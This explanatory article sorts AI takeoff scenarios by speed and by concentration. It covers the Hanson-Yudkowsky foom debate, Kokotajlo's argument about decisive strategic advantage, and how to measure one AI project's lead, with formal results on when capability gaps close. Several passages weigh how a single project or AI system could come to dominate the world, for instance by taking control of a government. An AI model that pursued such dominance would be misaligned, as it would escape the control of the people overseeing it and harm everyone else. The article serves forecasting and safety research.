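# Concentrated and Distributed AI Takeoff: What the Terms Mean and How Concentration Is Measured

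## AI takeoff and the proposal to sort it by concentration

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world accelerate sharply. A concentrated takeoff happens within one organisation in one country, while a distributed takeoff involves many organisations and countries. Both terms are fairly recent. For years, people argued mainly about how fast takeoff would go, and they often assumed that knowing its speed would also tell them how many participants it would have.

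The definition of takeoff includes "or" because writers use the word both for a change in what AI systems can do and for a change in their effect on the world. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, leans towards the second sense, in which AI goes from being a small source of influence to an overwhelming one. The two changes could come years apart if very capable systems went unused in a laboratory for that long. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

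The expectation of a takeoff rests on feedback: AI that is good at research can help to make better AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put the idea as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and human researchers supply a steady amount of effort, intelligence grows linearly. Eventually the system itself supplies most of the effort, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. Effort then grows with intelligence, so intelligence grows exponentially, or faster if recalcitrance also falls. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall or hold steady.

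Katja Grace (2014) laid this argument out step by step in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, and said she did not think it held. In one of her examples, Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching the web. If Google makes search 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small takes a very long time to matter. A project reaches crossover only if it supplies most of its own inputs, and she found that hard to imagine even for Google. The idea of crossover is therefore partly about concentration, since it compares what one project contributes to its own progress with what everyone else contributes.

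### Sorting takeoffs by speed

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning a machine radically beyond human ability. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These ranges leave gaps, so a takeoff of three weeks would fall between fast and moderate. He classified takeoffs this way because the time available limits how anyone can respond. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

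The meanings of these labels have changed. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, and gives the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as an example. A two-year takeoff is therefore slow by the textbook's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) measured takeoff by changes in the economy rather than in the machine. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Likewise, there should be an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. If neither happens in that order, takeoff is fast. He expects slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform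 the world.

An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years, it has to grow at about 19% a year, and to double in one, at 100%. If world output grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years, it doubles in four years. If growth reaches 100% only after that, the takeoff counts as slow, although it may still be over within a decade and is unlikely to seem slow to the people living through it.

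An advantage of Christiano's test is that nobody has to decide what counts as human-level. But as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, AI can improve gradually and still fail the test. If AI starts at 0.02% of world output and AI output grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%, world output rises by about 3%, 5% and 20% in the first three years, and by 142% in the fourth. Someone watching only world output would notice almost nothing for the first two years. The takeoff counts as fast because no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

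Others object to the term "slow takeoff". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* explains that its author had long assumed a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time, then realized that people were using "slow" to mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than an abrupt one, and the author weakly expects that it would. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* objects that people attach further, unstated claims to the label, for instance that in a slow takeoff the public will be aware of what is happening, or that it will be much easier to give AI the goals its makers intend. Larsen would prefer that people say how much time separates two milestones, such as the automation of coding and the automation of all AI research.

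Speed is still the usual way to sort takeoffs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists the points on which forecasters disagree and gives the one about takeoff the subtitle "Speed of Capability Gain".

### How speed and concentration became one question

Christiano opened his essay by describing the existing dispute over AI takeoff. People used "fast takeoff" to mean "a breakthrough within a small group" and "slow takeoff" to mean a "continuous acceleration distributed across the broader economy or a large firm". Each term therefore combined a claim about pace with a claim about concentration, or how many people take part.

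There is a good reason to link takeoff speed with concentration, since the same lead in time matters more when AI improves faster. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If the passage from human-level to vastly superhuman AI takes a week, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If it takes twenty years at an even pace, the follower trails by a fortieth of the distance. In the discussion below Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

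In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz also link takeoff speed to concentration (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do). They write that a slow, continuous takeoff probably involves more actors and spreads powerful models more widely than a takeoff in which one laboratory suddenly jumps ahead. But they think the number of actors also depends on when takeoff starts. If powerful AI arrives soon, the leaders are more likely to be today's top companies, most of them in the West, even if progress from there is slow.

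So the link is a tendency, and it is easy to describe worlds in which it fails.

A takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition and also highly distributed. For example, a university group might publish a method that turns a human-level system into a vastly superhuman one after three days of further training on ordinary data-centre hardware. If human-level systems were already common, forty laboratories in fifteen countries might apply the method within a week, with none more than a few days ahead of the others.

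Suppose a single state-backed company builds the first human-level AI, and its government controls the only factories that can make the necessary chips and supplies no one else. The company takes thirty years to reach superintelligence because each generation of the system requires new factories and power stations. It sells services abroad, and world output doubles over a four-year period long before it first doubles within a single year. This takeoff is slow by both Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions, yet all of the development happens in one organisation in one country.

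Some writers had distinguished speed from concentration well before 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo titled an August 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, where "soft" means roughly "gradual". The CeSIA textbook lists speed and polarity (how concentrated power is among AI systems) as separate factors. Even the contrast in Christiano's opening does not match the later terms, because it classes acceleration inside "a large firm" as slow. If all the acceleration took place in one such firm, the takeoff would be concentrated under the newer terms.

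### Ngo's spectrum

The newer vocabulary comes from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked on these questions at OpenAI. The researcher Matthew Barnett quoted a recent remark of Ngo's in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (October 2024). Ngo now preferred to describe takeoff on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed, rather than as fast or slow. A concentrated takeoff happens "within one organization in one country", while a distributed takeoff involves many organisations in many countries.

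*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a talk from around the same time, does not use the takeoff terms but helps explain why the number of participants might matter more to Ngo than the pace. Ngo proposes that people who work on AI risk should worry about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and care less about whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. Such coalitions range from terrorist cells to whole states. People who fear the small ones worry about decentralised AI, while those who fear the large ones worry about centralised AI. Which fear comes first can determine whether a policy looks good or bad. For example, publishing powerful models is dangerous if terrorists are the likely builders of bioweapons, but if states are, they will have the models anyway, and publication may help everyone else defend themselves. A forecast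 of how long takeoff will last does not settle which case applies.

Ngo's definition counts organisations and countries but does not specify what they hold. A takeoff "within" one organisation could mean that the organisation trains the best models, that it alone runs them, that it collects the profits, or that it can give orders to everybody else. The definition also fixes only the two ends of the spectrum, leaving intermediate cases unranked. It does not specify whether a takeoff among ten rival companies in one country is more concentrated than one within a joint laboratory of thirty governments, which involves fewer organisations but more countries.

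In an earlier post, *Preface to the sequence on economic growth*, Barnett was more explicit that he meant the distribution of economic growth. He called a takeoff local if growth is extremely uneven, and global if it spreads more evenly "across projects, nations, or people". Evenness could be measured across any of these three groups, and the results could differ. For example, growth could be even across nations while a few hundred people in each nation received nearly all of it.

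Barnett agreed in 2024 that Ngo's question was highly important, but considered the terms "concentrated" and "distributed" takeoff "too ambiguous on their own". He proposed asking separately about development, the provision of services and control.

### What a claim of concentration leaves open

An *axis of concentration* is the thing whose distribution is being considered, such as development, provision, control, capability, economic gains or political power. An *actor* is a person, firm, state, AI system, or coalition of any of these that is counted as a single holder.

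A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Others can then run and modify the model, so one firm can make a model that thousands of others operate.

*Effective compute* is the amount of computation used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training algorithms. Better hardware needs no separate factor because it already counts as more computation. If two laboratories train for the same length of time on the same chips, but one has an algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result, that laboratory has twice the effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency must be measured against a fixed reference point. Tom Davidson's report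 on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy uses 2020, and bases its analysis on the amount of computation that would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of that year.

In these terms, the claim "one company dominates AI" is incomplete in four ways. It does not specify what the company has more of, which might be capable models, customers, chips or profit. It also does not specify whom the company is being compared with. The company may look dominant beside other companies but much less so beside a government that can requisition its data centres. The claim omits the date, which matters because a firm can be alone at the frontier in March and have five equals by December. Finally, it omits the measure. If the company's model scores 97 out of 100 on a test and the nearest rival's scores 94, the two look almost level by score, but the gap looks large by time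 if the rival needs another year to gain those three points.

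## Capability: how far one project leads the rest of the world

The argument about concentration began with capability, meaning what AI systems can do across many kinds of tasks. Capability is concentrated to the extent that one system, or the project running it, can do more than the others. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether a single system could outgrow everyone else. Their posts and a transcript of their second debate, held live in 2011, make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

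### "Fast" and "local"

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called "foom". Fast meant weeks or hours, and local meant that one system would become far smarter than anything else around. That system would soon deliver technology that humans would need decades to develop. He noted that most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected to the locality.

Hanson expects rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. But he doubts that one system could grow so much faster than everything else. Issa Rice's wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as saying that what matters is the growth of a single AI system over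 "a broad range of tasks", compared with that of everyone else "at that time".

"A broad range of tasks" excludes a program that is unbeatable only at chess. "At that time" matters because everyone else will be improving too. A system a thousand times as capable as the whole world of 2008 has no lead if the rest of the world has also advanced a thousandfold.

Hanson measured capability as total capacity to do things, something like economic product. The world has roughly ten billion people, so he estimated that a system able to take over the world must be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person. He also thought it would start out far less capable than one person, and guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario needed over twenty orders of magnitude of growth in about a week. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two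 to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more improvement after that.

Yudkowsky also said that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument equally well, so by this stage the disagreement had little to do with speed. Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local foom, and that projects have kept secrets for two years before.

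### Why Yudkowsky expected one system to pull away

Part of Yudkowsky's case was recursion, the same feedback that Bostrom later described. In Yudkowsky's notation, y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y), so the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. An AI that invents a better way to store memories can use it to store its own, and then look for the next improvement with a better mind. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, but he used them to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue.

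Recursion explains the speed of a takeoff better than its locality, since a whole economy can also reinvest what it produces. Yudkowsky therefore needed a reason why improvements would stay where they were made. In 2008 almost every AI project had its own architecture, and no project could buy what another project's system had learned and add it to its own. He argued that even two AIs with the same source code would have thoughts written in different languages if each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concepts about it. Improvements to code would be equally hard to trade between systems built on different designs, so an AI would keep the compounding gains from its own improvements.

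He also thought that few discoveries remained, and in 2011 he guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as large as the existing work on causality. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same parts, yet chimpanzees take no part in the economy. If so little separates a weak AI system from a strong one, the project that makes the last few discoveries could end up far ahead.

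### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s to make itself better at building tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

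He then listed what widens or narrows the best competitor's lead. Leads grow when earlier wins help a competitor win again, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when the law stops competitors from sharing. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors use common standards, and when they buy inputs from one another. With more competitors, the best is further ahead of the average but closer to the runner-up. If quality follows a bell curve, for example, the best of ten competitors is about 1.5 standard deviations ahead of the average and about 0.5 ahead of the runner-up. With a hundred competitors, the leads are about 2.5 and 0.4.

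Hanson thought, based on history, that leaks had become more important over time. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of the spread of farming came from the first farmers expanding, and the other half from neighbours who copied them or interbred with them. The regions that industrialised first gained an advantage, but they needed one another's goods and others could copy them.

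Hanson called locality "the real sticking point", and traced the dispute over it to a disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small, modular ones. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share standards, the whole sector may grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. If architecture matters more, a project could jump ahead, but it would need a great many discoveries. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough.

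Hanson raised the same objection after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Better software may well make it easier to write better software, but if that feedback is nearly as strong outside a project as inside it, the project's lead over the rest of the world will grow little. A project that keeps its innovations secret also gives up the income it could have earned from selling them.

### What later AI systems suggest

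DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, using one neural network where its predecessor had used two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side of a debate with Robin Hanson. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how often events that large happen, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. AlphaGo Zero shows that a simple design can improve very quickly at a single task, but it provides little evidence about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across thousands of tasks.

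*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson probably did a little better than Yudkowsky on the debate's incidental predictions. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson admired, was not a promising route to machine intelligence. His expectation that AI would arrive before computer emulations of human brains also looks better than Hanson's. But Hanson was right that AI designs would converge. Most of the field settled on neural networks, largely transformers. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text, and researchers routinely build on models that others have trained.

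This removes Yudkowsky's original reason for expecting locality, which was that improvements would be hard to transfer, but other reasons remain. A technique that any laboratory could use still spreads only if its inventor publishes it, sells it or lets it leak, and a secret is more valuable to rivals when they can easily use it.

The review also finds that Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power. He thought a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. The need for large amounts of computing power makes it less likely that a small team's AI would take over from a basement, but it is a much smaller obstacle for a giant company, which may be able to buy more computing power than any rival.

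*How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019) distinguishes two reasons AI capability could come in large lumps. Innovation is lumpy if a few big discoveries account for most progress, and tasks are lumpy if one system has to do many of them together because splitting them up would be much less efficient. The technologist Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms, and that one of these services could be developing new ones. His critics replied that a single integrated agent would eventually outperform such a collection.

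Hanson compares this with the economics of "make versus buy". Firms grow when activities need close coordination or are hard to write contracts for, and otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. *How Lumpy AI Services?* notes that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, but that most scholars now think unregulated firms would not become so large. The comparison depends on how easily AI tasks split up, which Drexler and his critics disagree about. Even if the tasks are hard to split, that alone would not put one developer ahead, since ten companies could each build an integrated agent of about the same ability.

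### Four meanings of being ahead

The word "lead" covers several claims that can be true or false independently.

A *lead over the next best* compares two projects. A *lead over everyone else combined* compares one project with the sum of all the others, as Hanson's question does. Suppose one project has 40 units of capability and six others have 10 each. The leader is four times as capable as any one rival, but it has less capability than the six combined, who have 60 units. Adding capability across projects makes sense only for measures that can be summed, such as work done. Two systems that each score 60 on an exam do not together score 120. How to measure a lead is therefore a problem in its own right.

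A *discontinuity* is a sudden jump in capability, far above the earlier trend. It does not necessarily put anyone ahead. If a university publishes a method that makes every laboratory's models ten times as capable overnight, the laboratories' ranking stays the same. A lead can also grow without a jump. Suppose a project begins with a twentieth of the capability of everyone else combined. If its capability doubles every year while everyone else's grows by 50%, it overtakes the rest combined in the eleventh year without any change in its growth rate.

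A *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) is the ability to dominate the world completely, so it depends on opponents' specific abilities as well as their overall capability. A country with a small nuclear arsenal might deter a project that surpasses it at nearly everything else. But a project might gain a DSA with much less than half the world's capability, for example by using persuasion and lobbying to take control of a powerful government. A project with a DSA may still never dominate the world. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

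Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can form even if capability was never concentrated. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could create one by conquest, but states could also create one by agreement. If every state signed a treaty creating a world authority that could reliably enforce its decisions, the world would have a singleton even if forty laboratories had equally good AI.

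### Whether a gradual takeoff can give one project a decisive advantage

Many people expect a gradual takeoff to prevent any such advantage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff makes a world with many centres of power more likely, because commercial developers would license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up. In *Soft-hard takeoff*, Rice interprets Christiano as thinking that the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's and could therefore fight back fairly effectively.

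Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, disagreed in his August 2019 post. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave a probability of over 30% that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that at any time since the Industrial Revolution began, a country thirty years technologically ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company might keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries. No country had managed this during the Industrial Revolution, he thought, because discoveries leak far more from a whole economy than from a company.

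The argument does not need a discontinuity at any step. Its weak point was the claim that the leader could keep its lead. Kokotajlo found the mistake himself, and in his January 2021 review he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. Suppose a lead of 3,000 ideas, or thirty years at this pace, would be enough for a decisive advantage. Now progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, all of them public. The leader's 300 ideas now put it less than four months ahead. If the leader also uses these public ideas, and they make up 90% of its new ideas, it adds only about 110 of its own in the next year. Its lead is then about 410 ideas, which is still far below 3,000 and amounts to only five months at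 the new pace, down from the original three years.

Kokotajlo compares competing AI projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time remains three seconds. If a strong wind behind both cars, representing public research, provides most of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks sharply. When most progress comes from outside the leading project, keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

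He kept two of his premises: that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years during a gradual takeoff would probably be decisive, and that leads of this length are common today. In the discussion below the review, he agreed that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage. But he thought his main argument had been overturned, and that there was now a strong reason to think such an advantage unlikely "to the extent that takeoff is distributed". He guessed that if one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

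Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, though Christiano did not expect the same of a company. Kokotajlo had imagined the company taking over a government rather than fighting one.

### Who combines which answers

Rice compares how several thinkers combine these views. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The question marks are in Rice's original.

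| Scenario | Large changes to the world before AI reaches the critical threshold? | Intelligence explosion? | Discontinuity? | Decisive strategic advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | No? | No | No? |

Kokotajlo's row matters most here because he alone expects a decisive advantage without a discontinuity. Rice notes that the row needs splitting because Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind. Rice also finds the combination a little strange and perhaps unstable, since a project that gained a decisive advantage without a large lead in AI could probably bring about a discontinuity soon afterwards. That may be true, but the discontinuity would then result from the advantage, so it would not show that the advantage needed one.

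The table also depends on Rice's unusual definition of a discontinuity, which requires one project to suddenly have much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which describes part of a 2021 model of the risks from advanced AI, defines a discontinuity as a very large and sudden jump in capabilities. The university whose method improves every laboratory's models overnight would cause a discontinuity by this definition but not by Rice's.

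The 2021 model has separate outputs for whether there will be an intelligence explosion, whether there will be a discontinuity, how fast the economy will grow, and whether capability will be distributed. In the model, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion and ever-faster economic growth, but only Christiano expects capability to be distributed. Hanson also expects it to be distributed, but instead of an intelligence explosion he expects steady exponential growth, with the economy doubling every few weeks or months.

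In the model, the other outputs affect distribution. A discontinuity makes concentration more likely because one project will presumably reach the jump first. Faster growth makes it more likely because leaders may extend their lead before others can copy them. But speed affects concentration only through such intermediate causes, and all projects might accelerate equally even in an intelligence explosion. At this stage, the model covers only what would happen by default, so it leaves out the possibility that a government gathers most of the world's research into one project.

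Its definition of "distributed" is less careful. In one place, capability is distributed if many comparably powerful systems have it, and in another, if it is not confined to a few leading projects. If one company ran a million equally capable systems and had no serious competitor, capability would be distributed under the first definition but not the second.

### Whether automated AI research would widen the lead

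AI systems that do AI research could increase the share of a project's progress that comes from inside it. In Kokotajlo's analogy, each car gets a stronger engine, so the wind matters less. Suppose the leader and its rival both rely entirely on their own AI researchers and publish nothing. If the leader starts three years ahead, it stays three years ahead. But once both work ten times as fast, that three-year lead amounts to 3,000 ideas, which was enough for a decisive advantage in the example above.

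Secrecy therefore matters a great deal, and automation may encourage it. In the 2021 model, secrecy is more likely when a project gains more from using an innovation than from selling it. A project whose AI can turn each discovery into further discoveries has a strong reason to keep its discoveries to itself. Leaks might also help rivals less. If a spy takes a year to steal a method, and the field moves ten times as fast as before, the method arrives the equivalent of ten years out of date. Kokotajlo agreed that spying and leaks would probably not speed up as much as the technology, but was unsure whether this would offset the effect of public research.

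In the discussion of the 2019 post, however, Christiano objected that a project needs inputs from the rest of the economy, including physical capital, and that projects that trade would progress radically faster than one that used its innovations only in house. Another commenter suggested that a company can sell the use of an innovation without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This weakens Christiano's objection, because customers then pay for research that the company keeps secret.

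Followers also have advantages. Copying a successful system may be easier than inventing it, and if each discovery is harder than the last, the leader works on difficult problems while its rivals are still solving easier ones. Automation does not remove either advantage, since a follower's AI researchers can also study the leader's products.

How far one project can get ahead depends largely on what limits its research. The 2021 model includes one route to an intelligence explosion through software and another through hardware. The software route requires that better AI speeds up research without waiting for physical processes, and a single company could then make a lot of progress inside its own data centres. The hardware route depends on improving the design and manufacture of chips. Unless one project owns that whole supply chain, its suppliers can also sell the improved chips to its rivals.

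## Measuring the gap between the leader and the rest

There are three common ways to state a lead. A *score difference* is the number of points between two systems on the same test. A *ratio of effective compute* is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's. A *time lag* is how long the follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached.

Converting a lag in time into a ratio of capability requires a rate of progress. Suppose one project is three months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, three months is a quarter of a doubling, so the leader is 2^0.25, or about 1.19, times as capable. If capability doubles every month, three months is three doublings, so the leader is 2^3, or 8, times as capable. The leader's advantage can therefore grow while the lag stays constant if progress speeds up, as with Kokotajlo's two cars.

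Score differences are easy to calculate, but the last few points on a test may take much longer to gain than the earlier ones. A ratio of compute doesn't depend on any test, but outsiders rarely know the figures, and raw compute is a poor measure of effective compute. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and also publishes estimates of training compute. It roughly estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released six months later, took 5.8 × 10^24. The first estimate is about 86 times the second, yet the two models have almost the same ECI, 147.4 for Grok 4 and 148.2 for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot presumably made up the difference with better methods, but nobody outside the two companies can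 say how much each method contributed.

A time lag is the easiest of the three measures to compare across tests because it has the same unit on every test. It can be measured backward, as the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, or forward, as the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The two lags are equal if the leader and follower improve along the same path at the same pace, but the forward lag is longer if the follower is slower. Published estimates nearly always use the backward lag because the forward lag is unknown until it has elapsed.

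### Meek and mighty metrics

On some metrics, the gap will close no matter how fast the leader's resources grow. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) worked out which ones. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer, whose budget never changes. Better chips and algorithms help both developers, so their effective compute grows exponentially, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

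Let P(C) be the performance that effective compute C yields on some metric. The paper considers only metrics that are differentiable and never fall as compute rises. The second condition is mild, since a developer can discard a larger model that does worse than a smaller one. Such a metric is *meek* if, for all growth factors b > a > 1 and every starting level C₀,

P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

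Here t is time, b is the frontier developer's yearly growth factor and a is the meek developer's. On a meek metric, then, the gap closes in the long run even though the ratio of their compute grows without limit. Any metric that meets the two basic conditions and is not meek is *mighty*. The gap on a mighty metric may settle at a constant size instead of growing.

If a metric is bounded, both developers' results climb towards the same limit, so the gap between them must shrink towards zero. Metrics with this property are called "meek", and they include any test with a maximum score, whatever its subject.

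For unbounded metrics the boundary is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. An unbounded metric is meek if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

After t years, the logarithms of the leader's and the follower's compute are roughly t log b and t log a. The difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns a fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so a metric that rises as log log C leaves a constant gap between the leader and the follower. The gap closes only on metrics that rise more slowly.

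This second theorem requires the derivative of P with respect to log log C to be eventually monotone, meaning that from some point on it only rises or only falls. Without this condition, a metric could stay almost flat for long stretches and jump by one point at rare intervals. Even if it rose more slowly than log log C on average, the leader would reach every jump before the follower, so a one-point gap would keep reopening.

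Very few unbounded metrics grow slowly enough to be meek. With natural logarithms, raising compute C from 10^10 to 10^20 adds only 0.69 to log log C, and adding another 0.69 requires raising C to 10^40. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a metric is meek under exponential growth exactly when it is meek under power-law growth, where one developer's compute rises as t^b and the other's as t^a. Convergence takes longer under power-law growth.

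### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a follower both start with one unit of effective compute, and the leader's compute grows tenfold a year while the follower's grows threefold. Each one's score is 1 − C^(−0.1), where C is its effective compute. The score starts at 0 and can never reach 1.

| Year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score difference | Ratio of compute | Years until the follower reaches the leader's level |
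|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.684 | 0.423 | 0.261 | 412 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.990 | 0.889 | 0.101 | 29 billion | 21.9 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 54.8 |

The score difference peaks at about 0.27 shortly after year 6 and then shrinks almost to nothing. The compute ratio and the time lag both grow throughout. The leader has 10^5 units of compute in year 5, and the follower reaches that level at about year 10.5, 5.5 years later. The lag is smaller when measured backward from year 5, because the leader passed the follower's year-5 score of 0.423 only 2.6 years earlier.

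The gap in scores can stay the same or shrink while the follower's errors grow relative to the leader's. The gap is 0.10 in both year 1 and year 20, but by year 20 the leader gets 1% of the test wrong and the follower 11%. By year 50, the scores differ by less than half a percentage point, but the follower makes about 400 times as many errors as the leader.

### Why accuracy and error rates give different answers

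Test accuracy has a ceiling of 100%, so it can understate the leader's advantage. The logarithm of the error rate has no such limit. Engineers use this scale when they count "nines" of reliability, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three.

Fogelson and colleagues connect the two scales through scaling laws, which describe how training compute affects a model's ability to predict text. The usual measure of that ability is *loss*, and lower loss means better predictions. Leaving aside the part of the loss that no model could remove, loss falls as a power of compute:

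L = A C^(−α)

Here A and α are constants. Loss is also roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the right token, a word or a piece of one. If an answer takes T tokens, and the chance of getting each one right is independent of the others,

accuracy = e^(−LT)

When LT is small, the error rate ε is approximately LT. Substituting the scaling law for L and taking logarithms gives

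log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT)

The right-hand side rises in proportion to log C, which is much faster than log log C. The number of nines is therefore a mighty metric, although it is calculated from the same answers as accuracy. Adding a nine means cutting the error rate tenfold, and under Chinchilla, a well-known scaling law from 2022, even halving it takes about 90 times as much training compute. The derivation is idealised because it treats errors on different tokens as independent, whereas a model that misunderstands a question is likely to get many tokens wrong together.

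Which scale is appropriate depends on what people want the model for. The paper imagines two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours anyway, and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with an acceptable risk of failure. If a task has n independent steps, each with error rate ε, the longest task that succeeds with probability q has

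n ≈ −log(q) / ε

If q is one half, an error rate of 1% per step allows about 69 steps, and an error rate of 0.1% allows about 693. The first engineer may hardly notice the gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy per step, but the second can now hand over tasks ten times as long.

In games, the size of the gap also depends on the opponent. In the Bradley-Terry model, a player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x/(x + y). If a human champion has a strength of 1, one chess engine 1,000 and another a million, the engines beat the champion 99.9% and 99.9999% of the time. They are practically equal against humans, but the stronger engine wins 99.9% of the games between them. A budget smartphone can now beat any human at chess, so weaker engines have caught up for someone who only wants to beat humans, but not for someone whose opponent also has an engine.

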